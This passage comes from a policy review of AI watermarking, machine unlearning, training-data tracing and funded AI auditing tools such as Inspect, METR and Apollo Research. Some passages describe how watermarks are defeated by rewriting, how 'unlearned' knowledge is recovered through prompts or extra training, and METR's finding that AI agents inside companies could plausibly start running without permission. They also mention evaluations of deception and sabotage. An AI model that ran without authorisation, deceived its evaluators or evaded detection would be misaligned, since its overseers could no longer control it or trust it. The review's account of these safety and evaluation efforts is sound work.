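The code also sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making marks interoperable. Each company's detector generally looks only for its own text mark. A teacher who ran every essay through ten companies' detectors would get more false alarms than with one, so a shared checker will need a much lower false-alarm rate for each mark.

### Adoption before and after

Companies began marking images long before these laws applied. Google launched SynthID in August 2023, a month after it and six other companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar tools. On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced it would use SynthID for its images, and Nvidia, ElevenLabs and Kakao were also adopting it, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026).

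Google's count of marked images and videos rose from over 100 billion in May to over 180 billion by 7 October. That is roughly 570 million new items a day since May, compared with an average of 100 million a day before. The law came into force during those months, but the increase is not good evidence of its effect, because people are generating more images, the later total appears to include partners' output while the earlier one covered only Google's tools, and existing systems have until December to comply. Neither total measures the share of all AI-generated pictures that carry a mark, which someone looking at a doubtful picture needs to know.

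The law's effect is much clearer for text. OpenAI's earlier watermark had been ready for about a year by August 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Objections from users held it back, but as Willison (2024) noted at the time, those users were imagining a rival without watermarks. A law that also applies to rivals removes much of that worry.

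OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. Elsewhere, customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on. Its images carry both SynthID and C2PA metadata in every region. The company has the same models and engineers in both places, so the law is the obvious reason for treating European text differently.

Anthropic's case is less clear because it marks text from new Claude models worldwide. The company says it does this to comply with the AI Act and doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* attributes the change to new rules in California as well as Europe, but the Californian Act doesn't cover text. American users of Claude are therefore getting a safeguard because of European law, perhaps temporarily.

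Some Claude users may not welcome watermarking. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that if a press officer uses Claude to tidy or translate a human draft, a detector could identify the result as AI-made. The worry is reasonable for translations, where Claude chooses every word, but weaker for proofreading, where a few corrected commas give a detector little to count.

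### Who can read the marks?

By May 2026, people had used the Gemini app to check content for SynthID 50 million times. That is one check for every 2,000 items marked, and some checks must have been on unmarked content. Google was also adding the checker to Search and Chrome, and in October it announced a standalone website (Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Most people will never upload a picture to a checker, though, so a label next to the picture matters more. Meta has said it will label Instagram photographs that carry a camera's C2PA record. There seems to be no public count of how many platforms display these labels, or how often they fail to.

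Text is far behind. The law has put text watermarks into routine use, but detecting them is still at the trial stage. OpenAI still restricts its text detector, and Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service to developers. A newspaper that suspects ChatGPT wrote a reader's letter can't test it, even if the letter contains a strong watermark.

A public text detector carries a risk of false accusations, which 69% of users in OpenAI's 2023 survey expected from cheating detection. It would also help students check whether they had edited an essay enough to avoid detection. A funder could pay for independent tests of the detectors before schools start to use them.

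### How well the marks survive

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used another language model to rewrite parts of their watermarked passages. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked passage would still score higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. That chance was 99.8% before the attack, 98.8% when the attacker could replace a tenth of the tokens, and 83.8% when the attacker could replace half. The rewriting also made the text clumsier.

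Those results look much better than OpenAI's own, in which detection fell to 66% when testers replaced a tenth of the words. However, the methods, attacks and measures all differed. The Maryland figure averages over every possible false-alarm rate, including rates that no university would accept, while OpenAI fixed the rate at 1%. A figure measured at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, like OpenAI's, is more useful to a buyer.

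Even when text is unedited, OpenAI's detector finds only about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens, the shortest length the European code covers, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*. In a separate comparison of the EU's 24 official languages, again with a 1% false alarm rate, it found 69% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones. OpenAI can improve detection in the weaker languages by strengthening the mark, but Romanian schools would still be unwise to rely on it.

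SynthID's designers meant its image watermark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to PPC Land, but OpenAI warns its customers that heavy cropping or compression can make the mark undetectable. Error rates measured by someone outside the companies would be better evidence than either statement.

A determined adversary can avoid watermarks by using an open-weight model that doesn't add them or a service whose owner ignores the rules. Watermarks will mainly identify content from people who don't know about them or don't care. That is still a lot of content, and labeling careless spam and ordinary AI pictures helps a platform's readers.

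Watermarks are more useful for detecting a careless campaign than a single text. Suppose 60 of the 100 tokens in a post are green when chance would give 50. The score is only 2, which is too low to justify accusing the writer. If an investigator finds 16 such posts from one network and counts them together, the score is 8. Light editing of each post would not hide the pattern, provided the investigator can use the detector and the posts come from one source.

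A stronger watermark also has a drawback, because it can survive malicious edits. Someone could change a few words in a watermarked paragraph about a politician to make it libellous, and the text could still test positive. The detector would correctly show that an AI company's model had helped write the text, but readers might wrongly blame the model for the libel.

### Grants, company interest or legal duty?

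Company interest explains the early spread of image watermarks better than the law does. A watermark barely inconveniences the user of an image generator, and it lets the company say it is acting against deepfakes. AI companies also have their own reason to recognise machine-made content. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that developers have to keep synthetic text out of future training data because it is often worse than human writing. Google has more use for such marks than most companies because it also runs a search engine. But companies knew that rules were coming. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, two years before its marking duty applied, and companies were already under political pressure when they made their promise to the White House.

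Legal duty best explains the spread of text watermarking, since OpenAI left a finished watermark unused and began marking text by default only where a law required it. Google tested text watermarks on Gemini without being forced to, so the duty was not necessary for every company, though it probably was for OpenAI.

Grants come third, though they may have helped in ways that are hard to see. A company engineer may have learned the subject on a public grant, and European officials might have hesitated to require text watermarks if academics had not publicly shown that such watermarks could work. Interviews with the engineers and officials could test both ideas. If the people who built textGrain or drafted the code relied on the Maryland work, grants deserve more credit than they get in the table of stages.

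Researchers could use the deadline of 2 December 2026 to test whether companies add watermarks because of the law or out of their own interest. Starting in November, they could buy the same images and texts each month from 30 providers, through accounts in the EU and in a country without a marking law, and record which ones carry a mark. A jump in December that appeared mainly in the EU accounts would be strong evidence that the law caused it. If providers mark everything everywhere, the result will be harder to interpret, because they may, like Anthropic, find it simpler to have one system worldwide. The researchers should include small companies and hosts of open-weight models, since these have the least to gain from marking and the law may not reach them in practice.

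Such a survey would cost far less than developing another watermark. For text, however, the researchers would need access to the companies' detectors, and OpenAI still decides applications case by case.

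## Has funding made it possible to trace or remove what a model has learned?

Researchers have made more progress on tracing what a model has learned than on removing it. A non-profit runs a public tool that finds phrases from a model's output in its training text, but it works only for models whose training text is available. Watermarks can show that a model wrote a paragraph, but not which documents the model learned from. Nobody seems to have shown how to remove knowledge from a finished large model so that it reliably stays removed. The most promising result involving public money came from keeping the material out of the training data.

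### What counts as forgetting?

People want unlearning for two reasons. Some want a company to undo its use of particular documents, such as a novelist whose books are in the training data or a woman whose address is. Others want a model to lack a kind of knowledge, whichever documents it came from, such as a government worried about biological weapons. The novelist and the woman can list what they want deleted, but the government first has to decide which biological knowledge counts as dangerous.

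For a list of documents, the ideal result is the model that the company would have had if it had never used them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the usual, approximate version of this as

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \leq \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ is one retrained on the remaining data. Training is partly random, so $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the range of models each procedure could produce. $\text{Dist}$ measures the difference between the two ranges, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that still counts as success.

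Retraining a large language model takes months and costs millions of dollars, according to IBM's *원하지 않는 콘텐츠를 “잊도록” 대형 언어 모델을 학습시키기*, an undated article in Korean about teaching models to forget. One way to save money is to split the training data among several smaller models and retrain only those that saw the deleted documents. This saves nothing if the deleted documents are spread across all the models.

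Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, either by lowering the probability of unwanted text or by overwriting a fact with a different answer. Microsoft researchers tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a Llama model, and IBM reports that the model then described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. This result is hard to score because a model never trained on the books might also have given a false answer.

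### A contest to forget faces

In 2023 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted its first unlearning competition. Contestants had to take a model trained to estimate people's ages from photographs and remove what it had learned from some of those people's data. The competition drew 1,338 participants from 72 countries, in 1,121 teams (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). Google probably paid for much of the competition, since the organisers included staff of Google DeepMind and Google Research, and IBM calls it Google's challenge.

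Most entries had an "erase" phase, such as resetting some of the model's layers or adding random noise to them, and then a "repair" phase of training on the photographs that didn't have to be removed. Both phases together had to fit within about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

To score an entry, the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, a simulated attacker looked at a model's output and guessed which kind of model had produced it. The attacker's error rates give an estimate of how far apart the two kinds are:

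$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

FPR is how often the attacker mistakes an unlearned model for a retrained one, FNR is how often it makes the opposite mistake, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare events. If the best attacker makes each mistake 40% of the time, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is about 0.4, which is close to successful forgetting. If it makes each mistake only 10% of the time, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.2. The organisers then reduced the score of any entry that had made the model less accurate than retraining would.

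The retrained models still predicted 85.6% of the deleted people's ages correctly, because they had learned to predict age from everyone else's data. A method that reduced this figure to zero would have failed, because the resulting model would have behaved strangely on the people it was supposed never to have seen.

Several leading entries beat the best existing methods. The entry with the highest forgetting score discarded 99% of the model's weights, and its score fell the most when accuracy was included. When the organisers tested the methods on pictures of handwritten characters, only some of the leading entries still beat the existing methods. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reused the top three entries and cut their running time by up to half by skipping photographs that had little influence on the model.

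The organisers had to retrain a model 512 times to evaluate methods meant to make retraining unnecessary. Their most rigorous design, with 1,024 models in each of 20 repetitions, would require 20,480 models. That is feasible for a small model that estimates people's ages, but not for a large language model. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that if every use of a method needed such a test, there would be no point in using it.

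### Removing dangerous knowledge

Researchers usually test whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model by checking whether it can still answer questions on theubject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon, but leave out the most sensitive details. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The set cost more than $200,000 to make, or about $48 a question. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, led the project and presumably paid for much of it.

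The same team built an unlearning method called CUT. It records the difference in a model's internal activity between prompts that call it a novice in a subject, such as bioterrorism, and prompts that call it an expert. It then trains the model so that dangerous texts shift its activity in the novice direction, while its activity on ordinary encyclopedia text stays the same. The table shows the share of questions two models answered correctly before and after CUT was applied, where random guessing would score 25%.

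| Model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Zephyr also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network defenders need, but the average scores don't show this. Li and colleagues suggest that companies could give approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

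The biology questions are also flawed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. A person who knew no biology could use this shortcut to easily beat both unlearned models, which scored about 30%. The low scores therefore look more like a sign that unlearning disrupted how the models answer than that it removed the knowledge, which could still be stored.

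Researchers still use the questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method produces lower scores than an older one on two models, one of them again Zephyr-7B. A method that works on that model may not work on the much larger ones that governments worry about.

### Knowledge that comes back

Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge could return by running an automated search for prompts that would make the unlearned Yi model answer. After seven hours, the model still produced gibberish, but they tried only one question from each of two subjects.

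Later tests of unlearning had worse results. Yoon and colleagues collect studies in which supposedly forgotten material came back after someone reworded the question, asked in another language or trained the model a little more. Compressing a model to save memory has also revealed such material. This can happen by accident. For example, a hospital that trains an open model on its own discharge letters could undo the unlearning without noticing.

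In November 2026 Microsoft Research published a controlled study of the same problem. Hughes (2026) explains in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* that standard tests suggested models had forgotten certain information, but changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is the worst result and a poor guide to how a typical method performs, but it matters to a company that promises to delete somebody's address.

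A chatbot may also store information outside the model. If a company removes an address from the model's weights but leaves it in the chatbot's memory of past conversations or in a database the chatbot searches, the chatbot can still print it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model alone can't show that information has been removed from such places, or that it will stay removed after later updates.

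### Leaving the material out

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at AISI and the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI instead removed dangerous biology from the training data before training. A first filter searched for words such as "pathogen" and let through more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the rest into dangerous biology and ordinary science. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training. A stricter version discarded every document the first filter caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

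The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. Filtering did not visibly reduce the models' general knowledge. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One explanation is that these defences only hide a capability, which a little more training can uncover, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

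This is a big improvement, but it wouldn't stop a determined group. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end processors, which probably cost less than $200 to rent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think collecting good training text would be harder than paying for the computing, and point to the cost of Li and colleagues' questions as a rough guide.

Filtering has other weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a web search. Suppression methods help with this, but no defence withstood extra training and supplied information together.
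- Filtering out toxic language has worked less well in other studies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anything, while precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents.
- The models were weak by the standards of their size, and the researchers tested them only with multiple-choice questions.
- It can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

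Seven of the ten authors worked at AISI, so Britain's main contribution was staff time. The team ran its attacks on Isambard, a British research supercomputer. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors for developing the filters, and a Cambridge fellowship paid part of one author's costs. The work did not come from a call for proposals, so anyone who judged AISI by its grants would miss it.

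The project also gave unlearning researchers a badly needed point of comparison. EleutherAI has published both the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model is close to the ideal in the formula above, a model trained without the unwanted documents. Researchers can test a new unlearning method on the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one, without paying to train either.

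### Would successful unlearning satisfy the law?

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and companies may hope that unlearning will let them comply without retraining their models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning against relying on unlearning, and its contributors include lawyers and policy researchers as well as engineers from Google and Microsoft. Yoon and colleagues, funded by the Korean government, cite the paper to show that even perfect unlearning may leave a model's answers unchanged.

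Suppose a woman asks a company to delete a forum post that contains her address, and the company retrains its model without the post. The model may still print the address if another website in the training data lists it, even though the company removed exactly what she named. If the company instead trains the model to refuse questions about her, she stops seeing the address, but the post's influence remains and a later update might bring the address back.

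Removing what a model has learned from copyrighted material is also difficult. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission. If this makes the model better at mathematics in general, true unlearning should make it worse again. But a model that refuses to repeat the solutions and keeps the skill would pass most tests, and the company would still benefit from the copied work. Researchers have had similar trouble with poisoned data, which an attacker plants to make a model misbehave. Existing methods often leave the bad behaviour in place even when given the exact examples that caused it.

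Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. If retraining a large model for comparison is impossible, they ask researchers to name the best substitute or make a more modest claim. They would also accept keeping "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier comes with its own test.

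The strongest practical objection is that for many purposes it is enough if the model doesn't answer. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop users from retraining it and check every reply with filters. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often sufficient. The argument is a good one for a chatbot that only has to avoid printing an address, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models. Keeping the weights private doesn't solve the whole problem either, because Microsoft's researchers recovered facts with questions and prompts.

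A regulator should therefore ask whether a company is promising that it removed a person's data or that its chatbot won't repeat it. Testing the first promise requires comparing the model with one that was never trained on the data. To test the second, evaluators need to try persistently to make the chatbot repeat the data, and try again after each update.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

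Tracing is easier to check than removal, though it too can mean two things. Influence functions estimate which training examples changed an answer, while text search only finds where the same words appear in the training data.

*TRAK* (2023) takes the first approach. In one test, researchers trained a language model further on a set of abstracts, found facts that it could state only afterwards, and used their method to look for the abstracts containing those facts. The test has a clear right answer, but the model may not have learned a fact from the abstract that states it.

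The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, avoided the computation such estimates require by searching the training text instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models with all of that model's training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because Ai2 sorted the text beforehand. Its index works like a dictionary in which every position in the training data has an entry, alphabetised by the words that follow. To find "the space needle was built for", the software opens the dictionary in the middle, sees whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and halves the remaining part each time. About 40 halvings are enough. Each takes two disk reads, and the index has 12 parts, so every token in the answer needs

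$$40 \times 2 \times 12 = 960 \text{ disk reads}$$

The disks can perform 80,000 reads a second, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. In Ai2's test, answers averaging 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds on a machine without the expensive processors that AI models need.

The software then keeps the longer and more unusual matches, because finding a phrase as common as "one of the most" in a billion documents is not informative. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well they fit the conversation. A user who doubts a claim about Seattle's Space Needle, for example, can click on the highlighted words and, for most web documents, find the address of the original page.

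An AI model rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, which is good enough for exploration but not for proof. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, or that what it says is true. The tool can also miss a source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell about 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a ranking score, because each new name interrupts the match. Programmers checking whether a model copied licensed code would often need to trace passages longer than 15 tokens.

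OLMoTrace works because Ai2 publishes its models' training data. The core software is free, so a closed developer could run it on its own data. But showing users the results would reveal training documents, including any pirated books or private addresses, and companies already have legal reasons to keep those secret. Philanthropy seems to have paid for the tool, since Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2. A government grant for a better search algorithm would have been of little use without open data to search.

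### Who uses any of this?

| Work | Who seems to have paid | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS competition methods | Mostly Google | Published methods that other researchers reuse |
| CUT and the dangerous-knowledge questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Public code. Researchers use the questions routinely |
| IIT Jodhpur's unlearning project | Indian government | Research, with no published result found |
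| *Deep Ignorance* | AISI staff time, with donated computing | Public code and models |
| OLMoTrace | Ai2 | Public service, with at least one test by outsiders |

India's project is the clearest case of a government choosing unlearning as a research topic and funding it. According to the Press Information Bureau, the project aims for targeted unlearning in open-source generative models with as little harm as possible to performance. This is a risky choice because removed knowledge returns most easily in open models, which anyone can retrain. In March 2026, about 17 months after IndiaAI selected the project, the government magazine New India Samachar listed it as still under way. An older Indian grant has supported similar work since January 2024. The recipient's own page, RespAI Lab's *SERB Startup Research Grant*, reports promising tests of early prototypes.

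No developer seems to have shown publicly that a released product relies on unlearning. IBM researchers used unlearning to cut a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds without reducing its accuracy. But one of them, Nathalie Baracaldo, said companies don't use unlearning widely because the techniques are young and don't yet scale. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also calls current solutions immature.

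Filtering is closer to routine use. By 2025 several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful material out of their training data, though O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The companies were already filtering when AISI and EleutherAI ran their experiments, so the public work can't be credited with the practice. It did add a published test that outsiders can repeat.

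Some AI music companies claim they can remove songs from a trained model. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports on a project that tries to distinguish real removal from marketing. A musician has no good way to check these claims. She would need to know whether her songs were in the training data and compare the company's model with one trained without them, but the company controls access to both the data and the model.

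## Which funded tools for testing and auditing AI are in use?

The clearest success is Inspect, testing software that Britain's AISI wrote for its own staff and then released for free. Specialist groups that test AI models now build on it. India instead paid outside teams to make auditing tools, and by November 2026 the government's portal had recorded four downloads of one of them. Donations have funded independent evaluators, and the largest AI companies now let them examine unreleased models.

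### What an auditor needs

*Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) describes an AI audit as checking an algorithm against existing regulations and known harms. Suppose an insurer says its chatbot never gives one customer's details to another. To check this, an auditor needs access to the chatbot and preferably its logs. She also needs software that can ask it thousands of trick questions and record the answers, and a standard for how many leaks are too many. Someone must also be obliged to act on her findings, or the insurer can ignore them.

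Funders can pay for the software, the standards and the computers needed to run an open-weight model, but they can't get access to a closed model if its developer refuses. It also takes a law, a contract or a demanding customer to make a company act on test results.

### A government team's own software

AISI released Inspect in May 2024. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped other safety institutes, research organisations and universities would build on Inspect, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*.

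To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a user writes a script with the tasks, the tools the model may use and a scoring rule. Inspect runs the tasks, scores the results and logs each step. According to AISI's documentation, a user with an access key from another company can test that company's model by changing the model's name in the command.

Using the same software makes results easier to compare. If one laboratory reports that a model solves 40% of the tasks and another reports 55%, the second may have allowed more attempts, which an outsider can check in the logs. An outsider can also use the logs to see whether a model failed because one of its tools crashed, which would make a dangerous model look harmless.

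AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code. The best evidence of Inspect's use comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the group worried about losing control over the design, waiting for new features and spending weeks moving its old tests. Apollo switched after a three-month trial, and giving up software that works is a much stronger sign of usefulness than downloading something new.

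Support from the developers helped persuade Apollo. They often answered difficult questions within minutes or hours and had many requested features ready the next morning. Apollo also expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years, which few research grants would pay for.

Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add features such as secure test environments for agents and tools for studying a model's internals. AISI's account of Apollo's decision is slightly too flattering because it implies that Inspect already had these features and that they would have taken Apollo months to build.

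METR, the non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has built a system called Hawk on top of Inspect to run many tests at once. Hawk is open source and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

AISI needed Inspect for its own work, an advantage most funded tools lack. The team found out quickly when something broke, and the outside groups that adopted it do nearly the same job as AISI. A team building a deepfake detector for newspapers, by contrast, first has to learn how journalists work. Inspect's users are also specialists who can write code, so it would do little for an insurance manager who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe to buy.

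It is harder to say how much testing Inspect has added. Apollo could run its tests without Inspect, so the tool mostly saved it time and made sharing easier. A small university group with no engineers may have gained more.

AISI has since published an Engineering Playbook that explains how to run untrusted code safely, track calls to AI companies' models and host very large open-weight models, with AISI's own code where available. Every evaluation team otherwise has to work these things out for itself. Inspect still depends on people, and AISI's announcement now describes its creator, JJ Allaire, who led the AISI team that impressed Apollo, as the founder of another organisation, Meridian Labs. But because Inspect has so many contributors, it should survive changes of staff better than a tool written by two doctoral students.

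### Shared computers for looking inside models

Inspect mostly tests what a model does. An auditor may also want to examine the model's internals, for instance to check whether it still has knowledge that its developer claims to have removed. She could ask the model about a dangerous virus, record its internal activity and test whether a simple classifier can extract the right answer from that activity, even when the model refuses to give it. With a very large model, this takes more computing power than most universities have.

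The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University in Boston. NDIF is designed to run large open-weight models on shared computers. A researcher sends a short program, which reads or changes the model's internal calculations while it runs, and gets the results back. Many researchers can use the same copy of a model, so they don't each have to rent the processors to run it. The same program should also run on a researcher's own machine with a smaller model.

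*DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published by NCSA, the supercomputing centre that provides the hardware, puts the award at $9 million. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, listed $6.2 million as committed by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start. NSF is probably releasing the money in instalments, since the project runs until April 2028. The plan includes training researchers and students through a network of 63 universities and colleges.

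There is little evidence yet of how many people use NDIF. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 review of the national computing programme that supports the project, still says NDIF "will provide" insights into language models, though that wording may be out of date. The review counts more than 600 research teams across the whole programme, including teams studying crop pests and cervical cancer treatment, so that figure doesn't show how many use NDIF. The number of outside groups that ran an experiment on NDIF last month would be more informative.

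Researchers can't use NDIF to study the internals of ChatGPT or Claude, because the developers don't release the weights. The obstacle to studying open-weight models was hardware, which a grant can pay for. For closed models, researchers can at best develop a method on NDIF and hope that a company will let somebody use it on its models.

### Donations to independent evaluators

Philanthropists have paid for people as well as tools. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the group raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

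METR received $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from contributions, according to its tax filing, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, and finished the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending.

METR's donors now include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it no longer takes donations from employees of the leading ones. In an earlier fundraising appeal, its founder, Beth Barnes, was open to donations from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's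 funding.

METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments either, according to its *Featured Research*. But it relies on AI companies for a large amount of free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could reduce this free use without breaking any promise. A donor could lower that risk by paying the normal price for some of the use, but only for models that are for sale.

METR's assessments have become fairly regular. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can compare Anthropic's claims with an outside opinion. In May it reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

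METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without permission, but could not have hidden a large operation from a company actively looking for it. Assessing whole companies is more useful for this risk than testing a model on its release date, because employees may use the model for months before the public does.

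*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and says METR had no formal arrangement for access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can redact a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how it builds its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

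Only METR has this level of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. According to the article, Anthropic says a good outside evaluation requires expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Donors deserve some credit, because METR would have had no team without the donations that paid for its expertise and independence, but only Anthropic could grant it access and the freedom to publish.

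Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

More money may not produce many more assessments soon. In September 2026 Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). She had previously blamed this partly on the salaries AI companies offer. The best-paid person in METR's 2024 filing received about $268,000, including pay from a related organisation.

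Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $1.5 million for Apollo Research's start-up costs in June 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research*, and another $2.2 million in May 2024, according to Good Ventures. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) says it made the change because demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could keep up with. It is building tools that monitor AI agents as they write code.

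Apollo's grants look a little like the first grants that Howell studied, which helped small companies raise private money, but one example can't show that the grants led to the private investment. The new company bought Apollo's intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer, so the investors didn't get donor-funded work for free.

However, Apollo plans to keep testing models for AI companies, and it wants its first customers to be companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. Some companies may therefore be buying Apollo's products while it tests their models. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first, but the other two directors can outvote that director. METR's approach would better suit a donor who wants an evaluator with no stake in the companies'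 goodwill, though METR will need donations every year.

### India's public call

India selected two auditing tools in its first call for AI safety projects. One is a fairness test from the university IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that writes telecom standards. The other is ParakhAI, which is meant to involve citizens in audits (Press Information Bureau). In the second call, India added Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for language models (Press Information Bureau (2025)).

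The fairness tool is now called Nishpaksh. The telecom centre had published a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023, but hardly any software put it into practice. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, describe a web dashboard that takes users through the standard's three steps:

1. The user answers questions about seven areas, such as the training data and human oversight, and the tool rates the risk of bias in each.
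2. The user chooses measures of fairness and acceptable limits for the model's purpose.
3. The tool tests the model on data and writes a report in the format the standard requires for certification.

The simplest measure is the statistical parity difference:

$$\text{SPD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ is a favourable decision, and $A$ shows which of two groups a person belongs to. If a phone company's model approves 60% of city applicants and 45% of rural ones, the difference is 0.15. Other measures use the ratio between the two approval rates or compare the model's errors in each group. The tool combines them in a Bias Index:

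$$\text{BI}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(M_{ij} - M'_j)^2}$$

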